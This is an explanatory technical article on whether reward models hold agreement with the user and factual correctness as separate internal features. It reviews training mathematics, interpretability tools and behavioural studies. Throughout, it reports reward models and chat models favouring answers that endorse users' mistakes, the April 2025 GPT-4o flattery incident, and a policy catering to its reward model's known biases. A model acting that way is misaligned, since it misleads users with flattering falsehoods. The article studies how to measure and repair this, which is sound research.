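# Agreeableness and Correctness as Internal Features of Reward Models

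## How a reward model scores an answer, and what "separate features" would mean

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for an answer instead of predicting the next word. The number is a proxy for human approval. Developers of chat models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the chat model's weights so that its answers score well. The chat model being adjusted is called the policy. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the policy's weights unchanged, draws N answers from it and keeps the one that scores highest. In both methods, the reward model's scores affect which answers users see.

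Approval and truth usually go together, but they can part when the user is wrong. A reward model may then give a higher score to an answer that repeats the user's mistake than to one that corrects it, which is a form of sycophancy. Two properties are at stake. An answer has agreement if it matches what the user said they believe, true or not, and it has correctness if it matches the truth, whatever the user believes. If a reward model holds these as two quantities, an engineer could lower what agreement earns and leave the earnings of correctness alone. If one quantity does both jobs, any cut to the first is a cut to the second. (The phrase "reward model sycophancy" has another use, in Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, for a policy that caters to the known biases of its reward model, for instance by slipping in film recommendations.)

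### From pairs of answers to a score

The raw material is a set of comparisons. Each holds a prompt $x$, an answer $y_c$ that an annotator chose and an answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. Anthropic's public "hh" dataset has about 160,000 of them. Nobody in this process writes down a score, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

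$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

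If the two answers get equal scores, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change its weights the most. Under this formula, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the gap in scores settles at the log-odds of the human choice, so an answer that 88 annotators in 100 would pick ends up 2 points ahead.

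Developers make a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its last component. The post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains that this component normally turns the model's internal numbers into about 50,000 outputs, one per vocabulary item, while the replacement turns them into a single score. The post also offers a hypothesis, which it calls unsubstantiated, that most of what a reward model uses was already there after pretraining. If so, any internal distinction between true and false answers may come from the original model, with preference training determining only how that distinction affects the score.

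The model reads the prompt and the answer as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for each token at each layer, a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Only the last token counts for the score. The standard recipe discards the outputs at all the others, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes the final step as

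$$r(x,y) = w_r \cdot h_{\text{final}}(x,y) + b_r$$

where $h_{\text{final}}$ is the last token's hidden state after the last layer, $w_r$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b_r$ is a constant. The weights $w_r$ are the reward head. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model with 32 layers, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, and so does the head. The score is a weighted sum of them.

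Subtracting the scores of two answers cancels the constant and leaves $w_r \cdot (h_c - h_r)$. Which answer scores higher therefore depends only on how their hidden states differ along the direction of $w_r$. The states can also differ in thousands of directions perpendicular to $w_r$, but those differences don't affect the result.

Some reward models don't have a single reward head in this sense. ArmoRM has one output for each of 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. Generative reward models are language models that write their verdict in words, and they have no reward head.

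### Scores compare only within a prompt

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one can even add a different amount for each prompt, chosen by any rule, and the likelihood of the data stays the same. Training does not determine these offsets, so a score of 4 for an answer about arithmetic and −7 for an answer about geography do not show that the first answer is better.

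A sound comparison therefore keeps the user's message fixed and varies the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for example, centre the scores within each prompt before comparing answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user. Suppose instead that a reward model gives the answer "18 − 12 = 6" a lower score after a user who believes the result is 5 than after one who believes it is 6. The user's stated belief is part of the prompt, so these are two prompts, and the drop can't be read as the effect of disagreeing because it may reflect only a difference in offsets.

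### Four kinds of answer

Agreement and correctness each have two values, which gives the four cells in the grid below. The grid follows *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer agrees with the user | Genuine agreement: user believes 6, answer is 6 | Sycophantic agreement: user believes 5, answer is 5 |
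| Answer disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement: user believes 5, answer is 6 | Incorrect disagreement: user believes 6, answer is 5 |

An answer of 5 counts as sycophantic only if the model gets the sum right when the user offers no opinion; otherwise the model may be unable to do the sum. The natural counterpart for a reward model is to check that it ranks 6 above 5 after a neutral question. Praise is a further property, outside the grid. "You are brilliant" can precede any of the four answers, so Vennemeyer and colleagues vary praise independently of the other two. In the everyday sense, agreeableness covers agreement, praise and whatever else pleases the user.

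The grid shows what a reward model can and cannot learn from preference data. Suppose that, apart from the prompt's offset, the model gives an answer $\alpha$ points for agreement and $\kappa$ points for correctness. When the user believes 6, the correct answer 6 gets both amounts and the answer 5 gets neither, so 6 scores $\alpha + \kappa$ more than 5. When the user believes 5, the answer 6 gets $\kappa$ and the answer 5 gets $\alpha$, so the difference is $\kappa - \alpha$.

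Now suppose every user in the data is right. Training then determines only the sum $\alpha + \kappa$. If the annotators' choices imply a gap of 2, a model with $\kappa = 2$ and $\alpha = 0$ fits them, and so does a model with $\kappa = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$. Both have the same loss on every pair, so more data of this kind would not favour either one. When a user is wrong, however, the first model scores the true answer 2 points above the answer that agrees with the user, while the second scores it 2 points below.

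Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the general result that the effects of two perfectly correlated factors cannot be separated. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, make the same point about methods that search for concepts inside a model, and add that a couple of examples in which the two concepts differ can be enough in theory. A few mistaken users in the data therefore make it possible in principle to separate agreeableness from correctness, but in practice the estimate will be poor with so few examples.

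Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much accuracy suffers in a parallel case. They used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which each answer is marked from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the "true" reward as one quarter of the first mark plus three quarters of the second. They trained reward models on samples with different correlations between the two marks, then tested them on pairs where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% at a training correlation of 0 to 59.7% at 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. On fresh pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the damage. The gap between the two tests is already about 5 points at a training correlation of 0, so the training correlation explains only part of it. But the correlation across the whole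 of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so harmful correlations occur in ordinary preference data.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help much. In experiments on reward learning for robots, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that standard methods improved only slightly with additional comparisons before levelling off. It attributes this to samples that only reinforce the reliance on incidental features.

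Shapira and colleagues show that when a user is wrong, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can change the reward gap between those two kinds of answer. Comparing two agreeing answers has no effect on it. A mixed pair teaches the reward model to favor correction only if the annotator picks the correcting answer. Annotators who share the user's misconception will tend to pick the agreeing one, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens most where the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A preference dataset can therefore fail in two ways. It can contain too few mistaken users, or its annotators can favor answers that agree with those users' mistakes. In the second case, $\alpha$ exceeds $\kappa$ because the reward model has accurately learned the annotators' preferences.

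### Tools for looking inside

Behaviour alone shows which answer wins. To find out why, researchers work with the hidden states.

A hidden state is a list of numbers that builds up layer by layer. Each layer adds the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. The hidden state at the last token can carry information about the whole prompt and answer, as it must for the score to depend on them. Researchers can read the hidden state after any layer, so they can see at which layer a distinction first appears.

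With 4,096 numbers, a hidden state is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is difference-in-means. Collect hidden states for examples that have the property and for examples that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{property present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{property absent})$$

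Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that in all such findings the direction may be one of several ways the model represents the concept. Some properties may also lie on curved surfaces that no single direction captures.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it to a yes or no, such as whether an answer agrees with the user. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and measure accuracy on new ones. The reward head uses the same arithmetic and can be thought of as a probe for human preference. High accuracy is easy to over-interpret. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists conclusions people draw from it, including that the original model uses the information in its own task, and warns that the method supports some of these conclusions better than others. *What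 do your logits know?* (2026) says that probing measures whether information is available, "not causal use".

Probes need someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary, under pressure to use only a few entries at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

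Each $d_i$ is a direction, each $f_i$ measures how strongly that entry is active, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant. Researchers name each entry after looking at the texts that activate it. In a reward model, multiplying both sides by the reward head, as Nadaf does, splits the score into a sum in which entry $i$ contributes $f_i (w_r \cdot d_i)$, so researchers can rank dictionary entries by how much they raise or lower the reward. This split is exact only for hidden states at the last layer, and only as far as the SAE's reconstruction is accurate.

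Nulling takes something away. For a direction $u$ of length 1, it replaces the hidden state by

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ as it was. If the score changes, something that lay along $u$ mattered to it. If the score does not change, the property may still reach the score by another route.

Steering instead adds a multiple of the vector $v$ to the hidden state, $h' = h + \lambda v$, where a positive $\lambda$ strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. The researcher then looks for changes in a chat model's text or a reward model's scores. Adding the same vector to the final hidden states of two answers, just before the reward head, changes both scores by the same amount, $\lambda (w_r \cdot v)$, so their order cannot change. Steering a reward model can reorder answers only if the vector is added at an earlier layer, because later layers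 may then respond differently to each answer. Nulling can reorder answers even at the final layer, because the amount it removes depends on the answer.

### Four meanings of "separate"

The claim that agreement and correctness are separate features of a reward model could mean any of the following, listed from least to most demanding.

1. Both are readable: probes can recover agreement and correctness from the hidden state.
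2. They have distinct directions: the lines along which the two properties vary overlap little.
3. They are separately adjustable: an intervention that changes one leaves the other as it was.
4. They are separately rewarded: the reward head uses the two independently, so that what agreement earns does not depend on whether the answer is correct, and the reverse.

Being able to read agreement and correctness from a model's activations means little unless the test data includes all four combinations of the two labels. If every user in the data is right, an answer agrees with the user exactly when it is correct, so the two probes have identical labels and one direction will fit both. When all four combinations are present, no single direction can sort the examples accurately by both labels, so two accurate probes must use different directions.

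To call the directions distinct is to say how different they are. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A low value is less impressive than it sounds: two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. A moderate value, on the other hand, has consequences for anyone who wants to remove agreement from the reward. Let $u_A$ and $u_C$ be unit directions for agreement and correctness, with cosine $c$. Once the final hidden state has lost everything along $u_A$, a step along $u_C$ earns

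$$w_r \cdot u_C - c\,(w_r \cdot u_A)$$

where it used to earn $w_r \cdot u_C$. If correctness earned 1.0 per step, agreement earned 0.8 and the cosine is 0.5, correctness now earns 0.6. The repair has cost it two fifths of its reward.

Testing whether two features can be adjusted separately requires an intervention, because a model may not use them independently even if they lie in different directions, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out. Mueller and colleagues give an example from outside the study of sycophancy. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of two small language models. Most dictionary entries tracked just one of these concepts, but steering the entry that best tracked one concept often changed the readings of unrelated concepts too. Steering two entries at once had almost exactly the sum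 of their individual effects, so the side effects came from each entry itself rather than from interference between entries. Four concepts in machine-generated sentences are a narrow test, but it is enough to show that steering an entry can change several concepts even when the entry tracks only one.

Separate reward is the hardest to establish, partly because the reward head makes it look automatic. The head is a weighted sum, so it always adds the contributions along $u_A$ and $u_C$. But earlier layers can compute a combination of the two, such as "this answer corrects the user", and pass it to the head as a separate component. The product $w_r \cdot u_A$ also doesn't determine how much agreement matters. Nadaf stresses that a component's share of the score is a different quantity from the change in score when the component is removed, since later layers may compensate for the loss.

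Comparisons within a prompt are enough to test additivity. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 6, the user believes it is 5, and a reward model scores the answers 5, 6 and 7. The score for 6 minus the score for 7 measures the reward for correctness, because both answers disagree with the user. The score for 5 minus the score for 7 measures the reward for agreement, because both answers are wrong. Now suppose the user believes the answer is 6. If the model rewards the two properties separately, the score for 6 minus the score for 7 should equal the sum of the two earlier differences. A larger difference would mean that the model rewards agreement more when the user is right, which is an interaction a developer might well want to keep. A repair that treats agreement as a single quantity with a fixed reward would remove that interaction.

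## Behavioural evidence that reward models pay for agreement

These tests are worth running only on a reward model whose scores depend on what the user believes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first substantial evidence of this dependence. It studied human comparisons from Anthropic's hh dataset and the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2.

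### Early evidence from Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotator's choice from these labels. The regression was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held fixed, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

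In each test prompt for the reward model, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model scored an answer endorsing the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. Much of that 95% may reflect a reward for detail and fluency, because the corrections were short and unexplained, while each endorsement was the best of 4,096 samples according to another preference model. When the corrections explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

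Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's misattribution of a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat these misattributions and to slant its feedback towards what the user liked.

### Preference data with mistaken users

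Annotators' preference for agreement in the hh data could be harmless if most of the users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this by sorting comparisons according to whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader scored how much each answer validated the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which annotators preferred the more validating answer minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

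| Comparisons | hh | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where agreeing is also correct, such as responses to valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn from these cases to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

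The invalid claims are more informative, and results for them differ between the datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias towards agreement. Community Alignment aims to capture diverse values by collecting judgements from annotators in five countries. Whose votes a reward model learns from may therefore greatly affect whether it favours mistaken users.

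### Five reward models and a user with a suggestion

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of recent reward models. It examined five models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose members share a training procedure but start from different language models. The other two are a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from the OpenAssistant project, built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The questions came from four sets: PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers), BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks), GSM8K-MC (multiple-choice school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

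Fein and colleagues gave the reward model two versions of each question and had it score single-sentence answers of the form "The answer is X". In the neutral version, the user gave no opinion, and they kept the question only if the correct answer scored highest. In the other version, the user's message ended with "I think the answer is" and one of the options. The test compares rankings within each prompt, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts do not affect it.

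Fein and colleagues call agreement with a wrong suggestion "regressive sycophancy" and agreement with a right one "progressive sycophancy". In the terms used here, these are sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user | RewardBench 2 |
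|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 26.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 85.4% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column of results and 100% in the second. Even Skywork-Qwen-8B, the best of the five on wrong suggestions, switched away from the correct answer on almost a quarter of the questions it had got right. General quality does not reliably predict this behaviour. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores 10 points higher than the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on RewardBench 2, but it favours answers that agree with wrong users more often.

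Without the filter, ignorance looks like sycophancy. A reward model that ignores users and gets 60% of four-option questions right would still "agree" with a randomly suggested wrong option on about 13% of all questions, because its own mistake would coincide with the user's. With the filter, its rate is zero. Fein and colleagues also argue that a model that doesn't know the answer may be right to defer to the user, so they leave those questions out.

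The filter lets some lucky guesses through, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Without a suggestion, the model in the DeBERTa row ranks the correct answer first on every question, because the filter kept only the questions where it did. When the user suggests that same correct answer, the figure drops to 60.2%, which a reward for agreement can't explain. More likely, many of its correct rankings were luck, and any change to the prompt reshuffles them. In another of the paper's tests, on school mathematics, DeBERTa chose the correct answer over an incorrect one of similar length 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Its 63.3% is therefore weak evidence that it can identify the correct answer but rewards agreement instead.

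The evidence is stronger for the newer models. Skywork-Qwen-8B lost 4.1% of its correct rankings when the user was right and 23.7% when the user was wrong, so instability alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This is only a rough check, because a correct suggestion also helps the model keep its correct ranking. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would be a better control.

Results also varied by subject. Agreement with wrong users ranged from 11.7% for Skywork-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA to 86.9% for DeBERTa on mathematics, and mathematics was the worst subject for four of the five models. AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with the wrong user on 75.6% of the mathematics questions but 26.5% of the PlausibleQA questions. One plausible reason is that the candidate answers in mathematics contain no working, so the reward model has only a number to judge and may only weakly prefer the right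 one.

Fein and colleagues also report a "progressive" rate by subject, measured on questions the reward model got wrong without help. When a user suggested the correct answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with the user on 70.1% to 96.3% of these questions, depending on the subject, and Skywork-Qwen-8B on 35.3% to 57.0%. For both models, in all four subjects, these rates are higher than the rates of agreement with a wrong user, although the user contradicts the model's own ranking in both cases. Correctness therefore seems to have some influence on these two models even on questions they get wrong.

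Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on longer, free-form answers. For each prompt with a mistaken user, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer. The test did not check whether the reward models knew the correct answer, so some of these results may reflect ignorance rather than a preference for agreement. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models do not consistently favour agreement.

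### AI judges and their instructions

Developers also use ordinary chat models as judges in place of reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. A language model rewrote a neutral answer to each question in a sycophantic style. Human raters preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data preferred it at a similar rate. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it roughly 75–85% of the time. The sample rewrite both agrees with the user and praises their "insightful question", so the result concerns agreeableness in general and can't be attributed to agreement alone.

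A judge's written instructions can also lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small chat model, Llama 3.2 3B, against judges that followed 20 such rubrics, and against judges whose rubrics favoured the opposite of each value. They used GRPO, which samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

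After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the value-promoting rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test prompts, compared with 36.93% for their counterparts. The gap grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 2.95 at step 1,000. The effect is small, and the researchers chose the 20 values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions.

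### How optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues explain such growth mathematically. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The ideal solution reweights the starting policy's answers:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives answer $y$, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Let $p$ be the starting policy's probability of agreeing with a mistaken user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. The probability of agreement then changes by

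$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

so it rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one. A policy that agrees 30% of the time will agree 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 90% at $\beta = 3$. A policy that starts at 1% only reaches about 3% and 17%. The same reward model can thus do a lot of damage to one chat model and little to another.

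Under weak optimisation, only the difference in average reward matters. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the direction of the effect. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 in 95% of cases and 5 in the remaining 5%. Agreement has the lower average, 0.25, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy moves towards correction. At $\beta = 1$, the rare high scores dominate and the policy moves towards agreement. Comparing average scores can therefore miss a risk that appears only under strong optimisation. Best-of-N behaves similarly. As N grows, the outcome depends more on which kind of answer is over-represented at the very top of the reward distribution.

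The theory also traces the tilt to the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, a reward model with unlimited data gives agreement the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one, averaged over such pairs, are positive. A few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if annotators favour agreement by 60 to 40 on nine pairs and correction by 99 to 1 on a tenth, the average is slightly negative (−0.09), so correction gets the higher average score.

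To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues divided prompts by whether a reward model scored agreeing or correcting answers higher on average. Best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

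OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse in some cases.

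OpenAI released the model after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its launch process, made behavioural problems grounds for blocking a release, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It had already announced changes to its training techniques and the model's system prompt in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

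This account is consistent with the mathematics, since a small change in what is rewarded can visibly alter a chat model's behaviour. But OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, and the behaviour it describes includes much more than agreeing with users' factual claims.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Sycophancy in chat models can come from sources other than reward models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it on three benchmarks after each training stage of three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy had already reached at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These three models learned directly from preference pairs, by methods such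 as direct preference optimisation (DPO) that need no separate reward model, so the result does not show how reward models score agreement. It is still a reason to be cautious about inferring a biased reward model from a sycophantic chat model.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in OLMo 3 7B, one of the same models. DPO raised how often the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, from 12% to 32%. Yet the preferred answers in the DPO training data were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

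The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large, rather sycophantic model wrote every preferred answer and a small, much less sycophantic one wrote every rejected answer. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, it fell to 0.6%. If reward models pick up sycophancy the same way, checking their training pairs for agreement would not reveal it.

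*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model with no reward for agreement. In it, a company wants its AI to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Answers close to what users already believe therefore get less scrutiny, which can be enough to make flattery advantageous.

### What rankings leave open

Suppose a reward model scores the answer 6 two points above 5 after a neutral question, but one point below 5 when the user has said the answer is 5. There are at least three possible explanations. The model may still represent 6 as correct and give it the usual 2 points for that, but give 5 3 points for agreeing with the user. It may have used the user's statement as evidence and changed its estimate of which answer is correct. Or it may never have represented the correct answer, and ranked 6 higher at first by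 chance. Fein and colleagues' filter makes the third explanation less likely, but it cannot distinguish between the first two.

Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Claude 2's reward model then selected truthful answers more often, although its weights were unchanged. This suggests it had information about the truth that it otherwise underused. But every user in their misconceptions test was wrong, so a model that had merely begun to reward contradicting the user would have shown the same improvement.

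The difference matters for repairing the model. If the model encodes the correct answer but gives agreement more weight, removing the reward for agreement restores the right order. If the user's statement has changed the model's estimate of the truth, there may be no separate reward for agreement to remove. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to test whether the hidden state still marks 6 as correct while the score favours 5.

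## Linear probes trained inside reward models

If a linear probe can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even when users are wrong, the reward model holds information about correctness in an accessible form. Researchers can use the same method to look for agreement with the user. What a probe measures depends on how researchers choose and label its training examples, and the two main studies of agreement in reward models made different choices.

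### How researchers build a probe

Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer and a yes-or-no label. Researchers have to choose which token's hidden state to record, and after which layer.

Choosing which token to probe is easy for a one-letter answer. For a longer answer, researchers can probe the last token, which is the only one the reward head uses, or average over all the answer's tokens. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* found that the outputs of standard reward models are largely incoherent at intermediate tokens and become meaningful only near the end. That finding concerns scores, though, and a probe may still detect agreement halfway through an answer.

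The final layer is useful for changing the score, because the reward head computes the score directly from it. Earlier layers may represent a property more clearly. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that in ordinary language models, some intermediate layer outperformed the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often near the middle.

To get a direction, Fein and colleagues use difference-in-means. The alternative is logistic regression, which looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make the labels as probable as possible under

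$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Difference-in-means and logistic regression can produce different directions. Suppose agreeing and disagreeing answers differ along one direction, and hidden states also vary a lot along a partly overlapping direction for an unrelated reason, such as length. Difference-in-means does not adjust for the unrelated variation. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from that variation, which usually makes it the better classifier but moves its direction further from the average difference between the two groups.

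A probe needs to be tested on new examples. A probe trained on a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights, so it can almost always fit the labels of a few hundred training examples perfectly, even if those labels are random. The most convincing test examples come from a different source than the training examples, because a random split puts the same templates and topics in both sets.

### A probe for sycophancy

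Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe inside a reward model so that they could subtract its output from the reward. They used two open reward models, Starling-RM (7 billion parameters) and UltraRM (13 billion), both built on Meta's Llama 2. The probe's training examples came from four sets.

| Training set | Examples | Sycophantic answer | Non-sycophantic answer |
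|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions about language research (multiple choice) | 100 | Agrees with the user | Disagrees with the user |
| Sentiment of film reviews (multiple choice) | 100 | Repeats the user's wrong judgement | Anything else |
| Questions that invite sycophancy (free text) | 106 | GPT-4's sycophantic answer | GPT-4's honest answer |
| Feedback on poems (free text) | 92 | Follows the user's stated like or dislike | More neutral |

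Papadatos and Freedman included the film reviews because a probe trained only on the first set, of opinions, learned to give any agreement a positive sycophancy score. They did not want to penalise a reward model's approval of an answer that agrees the earth is round, so in the film reviews they labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong.

They also wanted questions that the reward model could answer. As a stand-in, they used Llama-2-7B-chat, the chat model underlying Starling-RM, and kept the review snippets it classified correctly with the most confidence. When the options were "(A) Negative" and "(B) Positive", the model got 100% of positive snippets right but only 15% of negative ones, because it tended to choose B. High confidence would therefore often have reflected the letter rather than the review. With the letters changed to P and N, the model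 got 75% of positive snippets and 96% of negative ones right.

The probe was a single layer with a sigmoid, equivalent to logistic regression. Papadatos and Freedman trained one at every layer of the model on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was above 90% at layers 12 to 25. They chose layer 16, near the middle, where it was 94%. The test set had only about 80 of the 398 examples, so the margin of error on the 94% is about plus or minus 5 percentage points. Choosing the layer by its test result also inflates the figure slightly, but 14 consecutive layers above 90% are unlikely to be due to chance.

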